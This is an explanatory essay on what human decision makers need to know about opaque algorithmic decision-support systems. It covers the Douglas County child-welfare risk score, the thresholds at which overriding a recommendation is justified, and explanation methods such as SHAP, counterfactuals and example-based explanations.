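# What human decision makers need to know about opaque AI systems

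## Opaque decision systems and the people who answer for them

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, ranking or recommendation to use in making a decision. Child-protection agencies use such systems to sort reports of abuse, hospitals to flag suspicious scans, and employers to rank applicants. The decision maker, who receives the output and answers for the decision, usually had no part in building the software. The system is often opaque, meaning that the decision maker cannot find out, or cannot understand, how it reached its output. Opacity matters most when the system is wrong, because the decision maker then has to notice the error and decide differently. Researchers and regulators disagree about what the decision maker would need to know to do this.

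### From case file to score

Douglas County is a wealthy, fast-growing suburb of Denver, Colorado. When a teacher or police officer there reports possible child abuse, a team of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers usually meets the next morning. The team either assigns the report for investigation ("screens it in") or takes no further action, and the supervisor approves the decision. In February 2019 the county began giving these teams a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, describe how they built the tool that produces the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, later analysed transcripts of the team meetings, covering 207 reports.

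The developers first had to choose a target, the measured quantity that a model learns to predict. The county wanted to know which children were in danger, but no database records danger. So the developers tried four events that the databases do record: a child's removal from home within 12 or 24 months of a report that the county investigated, and a new report within 12 or 24 months of one that it did not investigate. They chose removal within 24 months and acknowledged that it was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that people care about. Because officials decide whether to remove a child, a model with this target forecasts what the child-protection system will do as well as what will happen to the child. The experience of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggests that new reports are a worse target. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child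 Welfare*, the county's Department of Human Services (2024) explains that it dropped them from its own tool because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. A Douglas caseworker could see on the screen that the number concerned placement outside the home, but not that the developers had considered other targets.

The developers used 221,519 records from eleven Colorado counties, one for each child named in each report between January 2015 and September 2016. The records combined the state's child-welfare files with its files on public benefits. The label, removal or no removal, came from the same administrative system, so the decisions of earlier caseworkers and judges had in effect determined it. After the developers took out 41 race-related variables, 460 predictors remained. Of these, 218 describe the family's dealings with benefit programmes. Only 26 concern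 the current report, and they cover who appears in it and in what role, but not what allegedly happened to the child.

The data's provenance covers who collected it, from whom, when, and for what purpose, and how they labelled and changed it. Caseworkers in the transcripts said they did not know which records went into the score. Even the published accounts conflict. Vaithianathan and colleagues list Douglas among the eleven counties, while Eiermann and colleagues write that the training data excluded it.

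Training came next. The developers fitted three kinds of model to about 70 percent of the records and kept the rest for testing. The one they chose, a lasso logistic regression, gives each predictor x a weight b and turns the weighted sum into a probability of removal:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀))

The lasso part caps the total size of the weights, which forces many of them to zero and leaves fewer predictors. These weights are the model logic, the way a trained model turns inputs into an output. The team saw none of the weights and guessed what affected the score. Caseworkers thought it was especially sensitive to parents' drinking, and some expected a parent's criminal record to raise it, although the model had no data on parents' criminal records.

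The developers tested calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the event happens, and found that Black and Hispanic children were removed at the same rate as other children with the same score. They also tested whether the tool, which was built to predict removals, picked up serious harm. Children who had ever scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to appear later in a case of death or near-death. The ratio was only 1.4 for Black children and 5.6 for Hispanic children. The numbers were small and the differences were not statistically significant, but the developers thought they warranted vigilance and wanted call screeners to know about them. The screen did not show this information, which would help a supervisor reviewing a Black child's low score.

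The last technical step converted probabilities into scores from 1 to 20. Each score covers a twentieth of the children in greater Denver, so a 20 means a child is among the 5 percent at highest risk in the region. A report that names several children takes the highest score among them. At the time of the transcripts, a child with a 20 had a 35 percent chance of removal within two years, so about two in three such children would stay at home. For children with scores below 9, the chance was under 5 percent. The developers set no threshold at which the county had to investigate, so teams could set aside a report scored 20 or investigate one scored 1.

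After the team had reached a first decision, the screen showed a dial with the score and a chart of removal rates at each score. In the transcripts, caseworkers discussed only the score. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

### Decision support and automated decisions

Douglas County's tool is decision support because a person decides after seeing the output. In an automated decision, the output takes effect by itself. South Africa used an automated vetting system to identify who qualified for its Social Relief of Distress grant. The High Court found that system unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

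Agencies have reasons, including legal duties, to classify their systems as supporting decisions rather than making them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's assurance that staff will make all the decisions. A written answer from October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), states that the department does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, which leaves considerable room for indirect use. An officer can clear a claim that a model has selected but has no reason to open one that the model passed over, so the model settles part of the outcome before any person looks.

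The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, doubts that a human signature is enough to settle whether a system counts as automated. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a risk-scoring tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017. Officers kept the final say over custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS regards a process as equivalent to an automated one when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias). It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the process is automated and build their safeguards accordingly.

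Douglas County shows the opposite pattern. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed a team's mind. The evidence comes from one county, soon after the tool was introduced, and the teams were being filmed. Still, the Durham officers and the Colorado caseworkers had much the same formal authority over a score, and that authority is a poor guide to how either group used the scores.

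### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* that people use the word "opacity" for three different problems. The first is secrecy, when a company or state hides how a system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people affected by code and statistics cannot read them. The third comes from machine learning itself, because a model may combine so many inputs in so many ways that even its own engineers, with full access to it, cannot explain an output in terms a person could follow.

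The remedy depends on why the system is opaque. If it is kept secret, disclosure solves the problem, and an auditor can inspect the system in confidence where full publication would do harm. Disclosure does little for readers who lack the skill to understand it, so they need training or access to a specialist. Neither disclosure nor expertise is enough when the opacity comes from the scale and form of machine learning. The remaining options are to build a simpler model, explain the complex one approximately, judge it by its results, or keep it out of certain decisions.

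In Douglas County, secrecy was a minor obstacle because the developers published their method in detail. The model was a lasso regression, which a statistician can read. The developers found that another method, XGBoost, predicted removals better, but they rejected it partly because it was harder to interpret. Their best version of it had 500 decision trees, each up to eight questions deep. The caseworkers mostly lacked the skill and time to understand the score, so a longer account of the method would not have helped them. Their three hours of training did not cover the technical details, and some admitted that they had not read the materials. In meetings, they spent about twelve minutes on each report.

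Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give recommendations in prose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and AI agents that act over many steps among the new difficulties for human oversight. All of Burrell's problems can occur together in these models: vendors often withhold the training data, few users know how the models work, and the models have billions of parameters. Yet the lack of skill no longer feels like an obstacle. The caseworker who could not interpret a score of 12 could easily follow a paragraph that mentioned an earlier placement and a recent divorce and then advised an investigation, and it would read like a colleague's reasoning. But a language model generates the stated reasons as text, just as it generates the advice, and those reasons may not have produced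 the recommendation.

### What it takes to be in charge

A decision maker who merely sits between the system and the outcome may have no real part in the decision. To say what a real part consists of, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions, which also serve as a definition of agency over a decision made with an AI system:

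- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene, and what would follow from intervening.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or sheer monotony may prevent.
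- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and that oversight is effective when that person also has fitting intentions. All of these are matters of degree. They wrote with a dedicated overseer in mind, and they warn of role conflict when the overseer also uses the system to make decisions. A hiring manager, for example, must both find the best candidates and guard against unfairness. Most decision makers, including the Douglas County supervisor, have both roles.

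This supervisor might see a 19 beside a report that the team wants to set aside. The supervisor has the power to override the system's recommendation, since county policy lets teams screen out high scores. But the county planned to check these decisions more closely than the reverse. Managers would review high-scoring reports that a team wanted to screen out as they came up, and would look only periodically at low-scoring ones that a team had screened in. One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision because of the score. Even with self-control and good intentions, a supervisor who cannot tell why the report scored 19, or in what kinds of case such scores mislead, can only guess whether to override the recommendation. On the account of Sterz and colleagues, this supervisor is not yet responsible for catching the error, even if the supervisor's name is on the file. Gaube and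 colleagues call such arrangements an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it.

The two conditions may also affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These results concern what people felt, but they suggest that taking away someone's power may also weaken their sense of knowing the situation.

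The supervisor does not need a complete understanding of the model, because grounds for an override can come from the case. The child-protection field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025) starts from the observation that people may have information the algorithm lacks. In the Colorado transcripts, for example, a caseworker wanted an investigation whatever the score, because a child had been hurt in a fight with the mother. To use that knowledge well, the caseworker needed to know one fact about the system, that the score leaves out the content of the allegation, and the training had supplied it. Another caseworker attributed a low score to a family history that contained only a drink-driving charge. The model did not include criminal records, so the explanation was false, even if the team's decision was sound.

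Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much a decision maker needs to know, and about what, because the answer varies with the setting. There are six competing answers. Advocates of explanation want every recommendation to come with reasons, usually as a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Advocates of interpretable models object that these explanations may misrepresent how the model works, and want high-stakes decisions to use only models simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Advocates of testing think a decision maker doesn't need to know how the system works if it has proved accurate on similar cases. Advocates of provenance think a decision maker most needs to know where the data came from and why it was collected. Advocates of outcome specification ask the person only to state the desired result, and leave the means to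 the system. A sixth group doubts that any individual with twelve minutes per case can manage this, and wants institutions to hold the knowledge instead.

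## When overriding a recommendation is justified

Decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to find the facts that could change a decision. Knowing every weight in a model might never give someone a reason to decide differently. This method requires a threshold, which is how probable an event must be before acting is worthwhile, and a rule for revising a probability when the decision maker knows something that the system left out.

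### The threshold for acting

Suppose an official must either act (investigate, treat, detain) or do nothing, and that acting is right only if a certain event would otherwise happen. Acting when it would not have happened is a false positive, with cost C_FP. Doing nothing when it would is a false negative, with cost C_FN. If the event has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the better choice when

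p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/2. If a missed disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/6, and if the false alarm is five times as bad, it rises to 5/6. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) uses an equivalent formula from a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. In an example from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 50 points and getting caught in the rain without one loses 100, so it makes sense to take the umbrella once the chance of rain passes 1/3.

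How bad each kind of error is is a value judgement, and people make it even when nobody writes it down. Douglas County set no threshold, but a top score meant a 35 percent chance of removal, so a team that investigated because of that score alone was in effect treating a missed case as at least 1.9 times as bad as a needless investigation (65 divided by 35). To investigate because of a score below 9, where the chance was under 5 percent, the team would have to consider a missed case more than 19 times as bad.

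### Adding what the decision maker knows

The revision rule is easiest to state in odds, the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A probability of 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = the system's odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a fact suggests that a person is high or low risk. Among people with the same score, it is the probability of finding that fact for a high-risk person divided by the probability of finding it for a low-risk person.

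Suppose an officer must decide whether someone awaiting trial should report to a police station every day. The system estimates an 80 percent chance that this person will miss the hearing, and it recommends daily reporting because the threshold is 50 percent. But the officer knows that the person has just moved in with a sister who lives opposite the courthouse. Suppose this fact is six times as likely if the person will turn up as it is if they won't. The likelihood ratio is then 1/6, so the odds of a missed hearing fall from 4:1 to 4:6, and the probability falls to 40 percent. That is below the threshold, so the officer should override the recommendation. The override would still have been the right decision if the person then missed the hearing, as four in ten such people would.

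Now suppose the model had already used the new address. Its 80 percent estimate then reflects the move, so an officer who divides the odds by six counts the same evidence twice. The probability is still 80 percent, so overriding the recommendation is a mistake.

Or suppose the model did not have the address, but its scores are too high for people like this one, so that only 55 percent of those who score 80 miss their hearings. The officer should then start from odds of 55 to 45, and a much weaker fact is enough to justify an override. A fact that is half as likely to be true of people who miss their hearings as of people who attend lowers the probability of a missed hearing to about 38 percent. If the score had been accurate, the same fact would have left the probability at 67 percent, well above the threshold.

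The strength a fact needs to justify an override is the starting odds divided by the odds at the threshold. For a recommendation to act on a score of 80 percent, the table shows how many times as likely the fact must be if the person is low risk as it would be if the person were high risk.

| Threshold | Such scores are right 80% of the time | Such scores are right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
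| 1/6 | 20 times | 6.1 times |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 1.2 times |
| 5/6 | no extra fact needed | no extra fact needed |

In the bottom row, a score of 80 percent is below the threshold, so a recommendation to act is wrong even if the score is accurate. In the top row, the sister living opposite the courthouse is not enough reason to override an accurate score.

### Four things the officer has to find out

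To judge whether overriding a recommendation is justified, a decision maker needs to know what the system predicts, how often such scores are right for people like the one being assessed, which inputs the model used, and where the threshold is set and why.

The odds, the likelihood ratio and the threshold must all refer to the same event. Court records count every missed hearing, including those of people who were in hospital or whose letter went to an old address. An officer who reads the score as the chance that someone will flee may have a fact that is highly relevant to flight but barely relevant to lost letters. If the score's target is a poor fit for the decision, even a correct calculation gives the probability of the wrong event.

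People need more than an overall accuracy figure to know how often such scores are right, as the 55 percent case shows. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on belief updating in which participants looked at an image and then received an AI recommendation. Some also learned, for each true answer, how often the AI gave each recommendation. Those rates are still not quite enough for a correct update, because participants have already seen the image and need to know how reliable the AI is on images that give them the same impression. If the AI tends to go wrong on the same images that confuse people, its overall record makes it look more useful than it is.

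An AI system's agreement with a person adds little when both rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 percent of the sick and 1 percent of the healthy. After one flag, the patient has a 6.5 percent chance of being ill. After two flags based on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1 percent. But if both flags rest on the same shadow on an X-ray, the second adds almost nothing, and a doctor who takes it as confirmation may treat someone who is very probably well. Amin and colleagues measure this overlap with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their mathematical model, a person who ignores the overlap always gains from the AI when the overlap is low, but decides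 worse with the AI than without it when the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak.

People are supposed to improve on a model's recommendations by adding information it lacks, but they can't do so reliably without knowing which information is missing. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) calls this missing information "unobservables". Child-abuse hotline workers told interviewers that they were unsure what information their system had and wanted its interface to help. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) suggests that helping people reason about what information a system has and lacks may be more useful than explaining its inner workings.

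A fact missing from a model's list of inputs may still have affected the score through other inputs. For an experiment on house prices, Holstein and colleagues withheld three features from a model. Restoring the rating of a house's materials raised the model's accuracy by 6.23 percent, while restoring the type of heating raised it by only 0.80 percent, because the remaining features already provided most of the information that the heating type could add. The officer's fact might have affected the score in the same way, through something that goes with it, such as a change of phone number. In that case, its likelihood ratio among people with the same score is closer to 1 than the officer would think.

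Overriding a recommendation can also be justified when an input is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child-welfare call workers were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that the system had miscalculated families' past contact with child welfare, and that the workers could look up the correct history. Knowing the values of the inputs mattered as much to them as knowing which inputs the system used.

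A bare recommendation hides the threshold behind it. "Daily reporting" looks the same whether the estimate was 51 percent or 95 percent, although a modest fact could overturn the first and hardly any fact would overturn the second. The officer also needs to know the reasons for the threshold, since it reflects the harm that mistakes do in a typical case. If daily reporting would make this person lose a job, a needless order might be twice as harmful as usual. That raises the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3, and a fact twice as likely if the person is low risk is then enough to justify an override. An officer who thinks the courts are too strict with everybody disagrees with the policy, and no knowledge of the system will settle that disagreement.

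### What a fact is worth

Jessica Hullman and Jason Hartline of Northwestern University, with Ziyang Guo and others, have used this reasoning to develop a way to measure the value of information. They imagine an ideal decision maker who knows how every signal relates to the outcome, updates beliefs correctly, and always picks the action with the best expected result. The value of a piece of information is how much it improves that decision maker's average result.

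A fact that cannot move the probability across the threshold has no decision value, however much it improves the estimate. Shah and colleagues proved a general version of this and checked the proof by computer. They then compared five radiologists with a model on five conditions in 500 chest X-rays. With a threshold of 1/2, the radiologists' readings tended to matter most to the decision where they most improved the prediction. With a threshold of 5/6, the readings had no estimated decision value for 18 of the 25 pairings of radiologist and condition. Even in the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the reading left the best action unchanged about 97 percent of the time. The same must hold for facts about a system. If the threshold is 50 percent, a supervisor gains nothing from learning that a score of 30 percent should have been 20 percent.

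Information can also be worthless because the decision maker already uses it. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore measure how much a signal adds to what a person's decisions already reflect. They tested this on the task of telling genuine videos from AI fakes. A detection model's predictions carried about 65 percent of the available value, while people's judgements carried about 15 percent unaided and only about 30 percent after they had seen the predictions. The method can also identify information that people aren't using. For example, knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's judgements than to the model's predictions.

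*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that if an ideal decision maker has a case's features and the model's prediction, an explanation computed from those two things adds nothing. If the features include all the model's inputs, the prediction adds nothing either. Real people do benefit from predictions, so the theorem suggests that explanations help because of human limits. An explanation may help someone notice or use information they already had. It can also supply a missing fact. The officer, for example, does not know whether the model was given the new address, and an explanation could reveal this.

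The same group has used the ideal decision maker to redefine good reliance on AI. The usual standard, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) traces through 22 studies, is to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. By that standard, the officer's override would count as a failure whenever the person missed the hearing, even though the officer could not have known. The group's *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how often people go with the AI when it disagrees with them, and compares their results with those of an ideal decision maker choosing between the same two answers. It divides the shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and a loss from following it in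 the wrong cases.

What people should be told about an AI depends on whether they follow it too often or in the wrong cases. In one re-analysed experiment, on law-school admission questions, participants did both, but following the AI in the wrong cases hurt their performance far more. A general warning to trust the AI less would not have addressed this main problem, but information on where it tends to fail might have. In another re-analysed experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal overrides would have improved performance very little.

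### The objection that nobody decides like this

Officials do not multiply odds. The Colorado caseworker who called a 12 "very neutral", for example, was not working with a probability. Officials would also rarely have the numbers if they tried, and the officer would have no obvious way to get the figure of six. Amin and colleagues, whose own model is Bayesian, concede that its ideal user must know the AI's reliability, their own reliability, and how the two depend on each other. They also concede that people are far from knowing this in most real settings.

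The account sets a benchmark and does not describe how people think. Guo, Wu and colleagues say that their method does not require anyone to be a perfect Bayesian, and *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which presents an earlier form of it, lists as a limitation that it measures what an ideal decision maker could gain. Such a benchmark can show whether a bad decision was the person's fault. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Hullman, Alex Kale and Hartline that researchers in many experiments blame human bias when even an ideal participant could not have found the right answer from the information provided. Similarly, a perfect reasoner looking at the Douglas County supervisor's screen would also have had to guess.

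The reply is convincing within its limits, but the benchmark is better at identifying facts that won't help than facts that will. If a fact is worthless to an ideal decision maker who has all the other information, it can help a real one only by making up for some human limit. A fact that would help the ideal decision maker may still not help a real person, and may even lead to worse decisions if they count it twice. When Holstein and colleagues reminded people which features a model lacked, they combined the information differently but did not predict more accurately.

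People may also pick up some of these quantities from experience, without calculating them. An officer who later learns which defendants appeared in court could come to sense that scores of 80 are too high for a certain group. This is harder in child protection, because a report leads to findings only if someone decides to investigate it, so a caseworker who wrongly sets a report aside may never find out.

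## The view that each recommendation needs an explanation

A reason is easier to dispute than a number. Barot (2024), in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, points out that a person would usually have to repeat the inference behind a score to judge it and propose a better one. Advocates of explanation therefore want each recommendation to come with its grounds. A decision maker who sees the grounds may notice that one is irrelevant, that an important fact is missing, or that the law forbids using a certain factor. They can also pass the reasons on to the person affected.

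In one well-known case, a model that told wolves from huskies in photographs relied on an irrelevant ground. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues hid parts of the pictures, watched how the output changed, and found that the model relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background (Selbst and Barocas 2018, *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*). A user who saw only the answer "wolf" would have had no reason to doubt it, and the model would have been right on most photographs.

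### What institutions owe the people they judge

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for identifying poorly performing teachers, and used its ratings to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Their colleague Sarah Bax asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses cases like this to argue that people have a moral right to explanations from institutions they cannot realistically avoid.

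The right protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives to meet them, and challenge mistakes. They can't do any of this if they have to guess what the rules are. Evidence that something went wrong is often not enough. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the regulator, but most applicants would not have known what to do with that result. They would also have needed to know why the employers thought the test was a fair way to choose staff.

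Vredenburgh's argument supports only part of the view that each recommendation needs an explanation. It defends a right to an account of the rules and the reasons for them, with free experts to help people use it, because tailoring an explanation to every person would cost institutions too much. The Australian government, for example, used an algorithm that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work got false debt notices for overpaid benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. Publicising the method works when the rule itself is at fault. It would not have helped the American child-welfare workers whose system had miscalculated particular families' histories, since they had to see what the system had recorded about each family.

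Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. Even if they are right, a decision maker still needs to know the grounds for a recommendation in order to judge it. Many institutions also rely on their staff to explain decisions to the people affected. After Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, a state senator complained that claimants who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which document was missing. A caseworker who had the same notice but not the grounds for it could not have told them.

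### Feature attribution

Most available explanations are post hoc and come in three main kinds. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, matches each kind to a question a user might ask. Feature attribution answers "why?", a counterfactual answers "how could the result have been different?", and an example-based explanation answers "what other cases are like this one?"

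A feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs, giving each a number for how far it raised or lowered the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its method, SHAP, on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

Suppose a lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will default. The estimate is 0.2 without the applicant's income or address, 0.4 with only the income, 0.5 with only the address, and 0.9 with both. How much each input adds to the estimate depends on which is included first, so the method averages over the possible orders.

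| Order | Income adds | Address adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then address | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Address, then income | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The two values add up to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. For a model with M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

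The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up contributions, this is the only one in which the contributions sum to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

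A loan officer who sees these figures learns that the address counted for more than the income. The officer can then check that the address is current, and ask whether it has anything to do with repaying a loan or merely indicates the applicant's race. But the officer could easily misuse the figures. Suppose the address turns out to be wrong. Without it, the model would give 0.4, a drop of 0.5, but an officer who subtracted the address's Shapley value of 0.4 would get 0.5. The results differ because part of the risk comes from the combination of this income with this address, and the Shapley value splits that part equally between them.

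The calculation is also harder for real models. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the method fills the gaps with values from other people and averages the results. A model with the 460 predictors used in Douglas County has more than 10¹³⁸ possible sets of inputs. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that SHAP's general-purpose version avoids working through them all by assuming that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Income and address are not independent, so a tool may average over combinations that rarely occur, such as a very low income and an address on the most expensive street in town. Researchers dispute how faithfully the resulting figures describe the model.

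Each input's share is easier to calculate for a weighted sum like the one inside Douglas County's model. If the inputs are independent, the share is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the family's value and the average value. A full list of these shares would have helped the caseworkers who thought that a parent's criminal record raised the score, because criminal records would not have been on it. A list of the top five would have helped less, because the caseworkers could not have told whether criminal records were absent from the model or ranked below fifth.

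### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it on an income of £45,000. Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without having to understand the model.

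To find a counterfactual, a computer keeps the model f fixed and searches for the smallest change of input that flips the output. If x is the person's actual data and y′ is the desired output, it looks for altered data x′ that

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here d is a measure of distance, and somebody has to choose it, because there is no natural way to compare a year of employment with £1,000 of income. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs.

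One test of the method used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One Black student had an exam score of 28 and a predicted grade below the average. The prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. An admissions officer who read this would know that race affected the prediction, and could refuse to rely on it.

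A counterfactual that leaves out race does not show that the model ignores race. For white students, the same network's counterfactuals changed only the exam score. Counterfactuals also depend on how distance is measured. With a distance that ignored the different scales of the inputs, the search left the Black student's exam score almost unchanged, at 28.9, and raised the earlier grade average from 3.3 to 5.3, which is outside the normal range.

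A counterfactual helps an overseer mainly by showing which recorded facts to check. Wachter and colleagues note that someone looking for an error may otherwise have to check tens of thousands of items. A caseworker with twelve minutes can look up one or two. A counterfactual also gives some idea of how close the case is to the threshold.

A counterfactual explanation does not necessarily give the main reason for the result. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that an applicant who learns about a near miss might never hear of another factor that counted heavily against them. There may also be many counterfactuals. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes explanations that give necessary reasons, which are concise but do not always exist, from those that give sufficient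 reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. Barocas and colleagues worry that having several explanations to choose from gives power to whoever selects the reasons. They write about lenders and applicants, but a vendor has the same power over an official who uses its system.

### Similar past cases

An example-based explanation shows past cases that resemble the present one and had similar results. The Douglas County supervisor with a score of 19 might see five earlier reports that also scored 19, along with what happened to the children. The supervisor needs no statistics to understand these examples, and comparing them resembles what experienced staff already do when a file reminds them of another. If the five families all had long histories of benefit claims and this family's is short, the supervisor has a reason to look closer. The outcomes would also give a rough idea of how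 often such scores are right, though five cases are far too few to measure it.

Cases with contrasting results can be more informative. Selbst and Barocas describe a proposal from a working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to explain a decision using similar cases that ended differently, or different cases that ended the same way. Examples can also prepare people before they start using a system. Barot describes an experiment in which Mozannar and colleagues trained people on selected cases where an AI was confident and right, confident and wrong, or unsure.

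As with counterfactuals, somebody has to decide what counts as similar. The examples also do not show which resemblance the model used. The supervisor might think the families are alike because of the parents' drinking, when the model matched them on benefit records.

### What all three leave out

All three kinds of explanation describe how a model treats its inputs, and a model can treat them consistently for no good reason. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their counterfactuals are not causal claims about the world. Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. This trust depends on the person's birth date, but birth dates do not make people trustworthy. Acting on an explanation can therefore go wrong. A lender might tell an applicant to earn more, but Barocas and colleagues point out that changing jobs for higher pay also resets the applicant's length of employment,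 so the model may refuse the loan again.

The explanations also don't show whether the developers chose the right outcome to predict. In Douglas County, even a perfect explanation would account only for the predicted removal from home. A caseworker who took the score to mean danger would wrongly read the explanation as reasons to think the child was in danger.

A model can also learn a rule from bad training data, and an explanation can describe that rule correctly. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had linked asthma with a lower risk of death. Selbst and Barocas explain that patients with asthma had done better in the data because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got faster, more focused treatment. An explanation could show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. The doctor would have to know why,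 and realise that a hospital would endanger these patients if it used the prediction to withhold that treatment.

Of the four things the officer in the bail example had to find out, explanations are therefore most useful for learning which inputs the model used. They give at most a hint of the threshold and of how often such scores are right, and they don't explain the target. Across the experiments that Haag combined, people also performed little better with explanations than with the AI's output alone.

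### Describing a rule and justifying it

Selbst and Barocas argue that people who demand explanations confuse two problems, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness. Inscrutability is the opacity that Burrell traced to machine learning itself. A model is nonintuitive when people can state its rule but cannot give a sensible reason why it should hold. A good description of the rule addresses inscrutability, but the rule may still lack a justification.

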